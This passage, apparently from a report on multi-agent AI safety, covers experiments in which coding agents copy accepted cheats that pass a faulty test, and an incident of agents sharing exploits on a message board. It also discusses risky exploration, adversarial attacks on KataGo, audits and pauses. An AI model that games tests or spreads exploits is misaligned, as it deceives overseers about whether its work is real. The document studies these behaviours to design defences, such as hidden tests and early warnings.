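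We can interpret these results as agents learning about an untried action, although Vaid does not describe them this way. An agent that never cheats does not observe the outcome of cheating, but it learns from the record that a cheat can pass and be accepted, much as other firms learn from one peaceful entry that the incumbent accommodates. One result fits this reading particularly well. When Vaid told single agents only that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and were not told this.

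Other results fit this explanation less well. The agents could run the visible tests themselves, so they could find out whether a cheat would pass without a teammate. If they were learning that cheating pays, seeing a cheat rejected should have discouraged them. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take acceptance as permission, because it shows what the group tolerates. The record may also give them a method, since it contains working code for a test that no honest solution can pass. The second explanation is close to imitation, and it fits the finding that 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat when Vaid removed the labels but kept the sentence about acceptance. But when single agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, cheating rose only from 4 to 12 in 60, so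 having a method was not enough for most of them. The agents may have responded to permission, method and information about consequences together.

The agents' existing inclinations may matter too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have influenced agents that were already inclined to misbehave. This selection effect cannot explain the differences in Vaid's experiments, because the experimenter decided what each agent saw.

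Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its record contained an accepted cheat. The rates may also change quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

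### Exploration when mistakes are irreversible

Agents could explore more, to leave fewer situations unfamiliar. Much of reinforcement-learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and proves that an agent that explores enough to guarantee near-optimal behaviour will eventually either meet with disaster or lose the ability to cause one.

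Their main theorem is about strongly asymptotically optimal agents, whose gap to the best attainable value shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. The environment never restarts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the value of the agent's future does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Under these conditions, for any event *E*, with probability 1,

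*E* happens, or *E* becomes inaccessible.

An event *E* is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to follow some fixed computable plan that would cause *E* with probability at least *ε* > 0. If *E* is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or eventually stops getting such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

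The proof relies on two environments that agree on everything the agent has seen, as the impossibility argument does. Suppose the agent tries a dangerous plan a few times and then never again. Some other computable environment has behaved exactly like the true one so far, but would give maximum reward forever if the agent tried the plan once more. In that environment the agent would be missing the best possible future, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore try the plan infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the chance. If each attempt carries a probability of at least *ε* of disaster, the probability of surviving *n* attempts is at most

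(1 − *ε*)^*n*,

which shrinks to zero. With *ε* = 0.01, an agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

A second theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose gap only has to shrink on average over time. For these agents, either *E* happens or they stop getting regular opportunities to cause it. Thompson samplers are in this group, so the exploration that leads them to approximate best responses also exposes them to this danger.

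A Bayesian agent can avoid the danger by giving up exploration. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give 1. Trying again is then worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent stops trying it and won't find out if it later starts to give 1.

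The theorems apply to agents that must do well in every computable environment. An agent that can rule out most of those environments has less to test, so not all exploration is reckless. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a trained pilot or surgeon. It learns to do at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Relying on the mentor protects the agent only as far as the mentor is careful, and the agent may never learn about safe opportunities that the mentor avoids.

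### Simulated deviations

In a simulator, where mistakes do no lasting harm, developers can make one agent depart from its usual behaviour and observe how the others respond. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents against varied partners, including malicious ones, and checking whether several agents can together get around safeguards that stop each of them alone. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) presents a framework for safety testing in which agents interact in simulated scenarios modelled on human societies.

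The number of possible deviations grows rapidly with the number of actions changed. Suppose ten agents each act 20 times, and each action has five alternatives. There are 1,000 ways to change one action, about 500,000 ways to change two and about 164 million ways to change three. Developers can't test them all, and testing one change at a time can miss profitable plans that require several changes, as in the pricing experiments.

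A trained adversary searches more efficiently because it concentrates on deviations that seem to hurt its target. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that found weaknesses in KataGo which, as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited in three years of public use. But failing to find an attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Several of the attackers in the nine-round Go experiment did badly against the version of KataGo they were trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues think the attackers' training had got stuck, because a later attacker beat all the versions.

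A simulation can also be wrong about how the other participants would respond. According to Hammond and colleagues, more accurate simulations take more resources to run and are harder to analyse. They suggest studying large populations with smaller language models trained to imitate larger ones. The smaller models may match the larger ones in familiar situations but differ in the rare situations that the test is meant to explore.

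### Starting from unusual states

Developers can start some episodes in a rare situation instead of waiting for agents to reach it. If ordinary play reaches a subgame once in 100 million episodes, starting 0.08% of episodes there gives the agents 80 visits per 100,000 episodes. This solves the problem of low visit counts, including for subgames that only two simultaneous deviations would reach.

KataGo's developer used this method, and it worked against the attack that supplied the starting positions. It did not work against variations of that attack that a human would find no harder to handle. Developers therefore have to choose starting states that cover the ways an unfamiliar situation can vary, and they may not know what those ways are. Hammond and colleagues recommend automated methods for generating training environments, with attention to rare situations where failure could be catastrophic.

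This is harder for agents with memories. A Go position and its recent moves contain nearly everything a player needs, but an agent that has negotiated with a partner for weeks responds to the whole conversation. To start such an agent in the middle of a dispute, the developer has to invent the conversation that led to it. Vaid's results suggest that the details of an invented history can matter a lot. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

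### Random audits

Developers can also check a random sample of agents' actions after deployment. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cheating if nobody checks the action and loses 10 if somebody does. Cheating then has a negative expected payoff if developers check more than one action in eleven.

Audits deter an agent only if it knows about the penalty. An agent that has never cheated may see many audits without learning that cheats are penalised. If auditors checked a tenth of submissions, an agent that learns only from its own rewards would get away with cheating nine times on average before its first penalty. Publishing audit results could teach agents about the penalty sooner. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied fell from 96% to 68%. The experiment tested only one announced reversal,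 so it does not show what regular audits would achieve.

Audits of ordinary behaviour are also limited to what agents have done. Auditors could check every sale in a market without learning how the incumbent would treat an entrant. To find out, they would have to stage an entry, for example by paying a firm to enter for one round. Repeating such tests at random would make entry part of normal play, and the incumbent could learn that fighting is a mistake. The tests would occasionally cause a real price war, which may be acceptable in a small market but would not be in a power grid.

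### Telling agents the rules

Telling agents how their environment works can replace some experience, as it does for an incumbent that knows its payoffs. But this helps only if the agents use that information, and KataGo sometimes did not. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule prohibited. One of the attackers still got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule stopped it from recapturing.

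Prohibiting an action is different from stating its consequences. All of Vaid's agents were instructed not to cheat, but most still cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. Telling them, truthfully, that code passing the visible tests is accepted made cheating more common. An agent that wants its work accepted can use an accurate description of the checking process to get around it.

Warnings from other agents worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed an earlier cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the record labelled that cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

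Even agents that follow their rules can fail together if the rules conflict, as the two driving models did. Agents from different companies need common conventions for situations where they have no time to negotiate.

### Limiting the damage

Some precautions do not require developers to predict what agents will do in unfamiliar situations. Hammond and colleagues suggest introducing new systems gradually, and pausing interactions or returning to earlier strategies when behaviour moves outside set limits. They also discuss tools for undoing agents' actions, which would make exploration safer because some mistakes could be reversed.

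Stock exchanges already use automatic pauses. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at that time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse but did not start it. A temporary halt in trading gave people time to react to the much faster programs.

A pause helps only if it comes before the serious harm, and some actions, such as releasing private data, cause harm immediately. Pauses are also unusual, and agents that have never experienced one may all rush to act when it ends, so developers need to test what happens during and after a pause.
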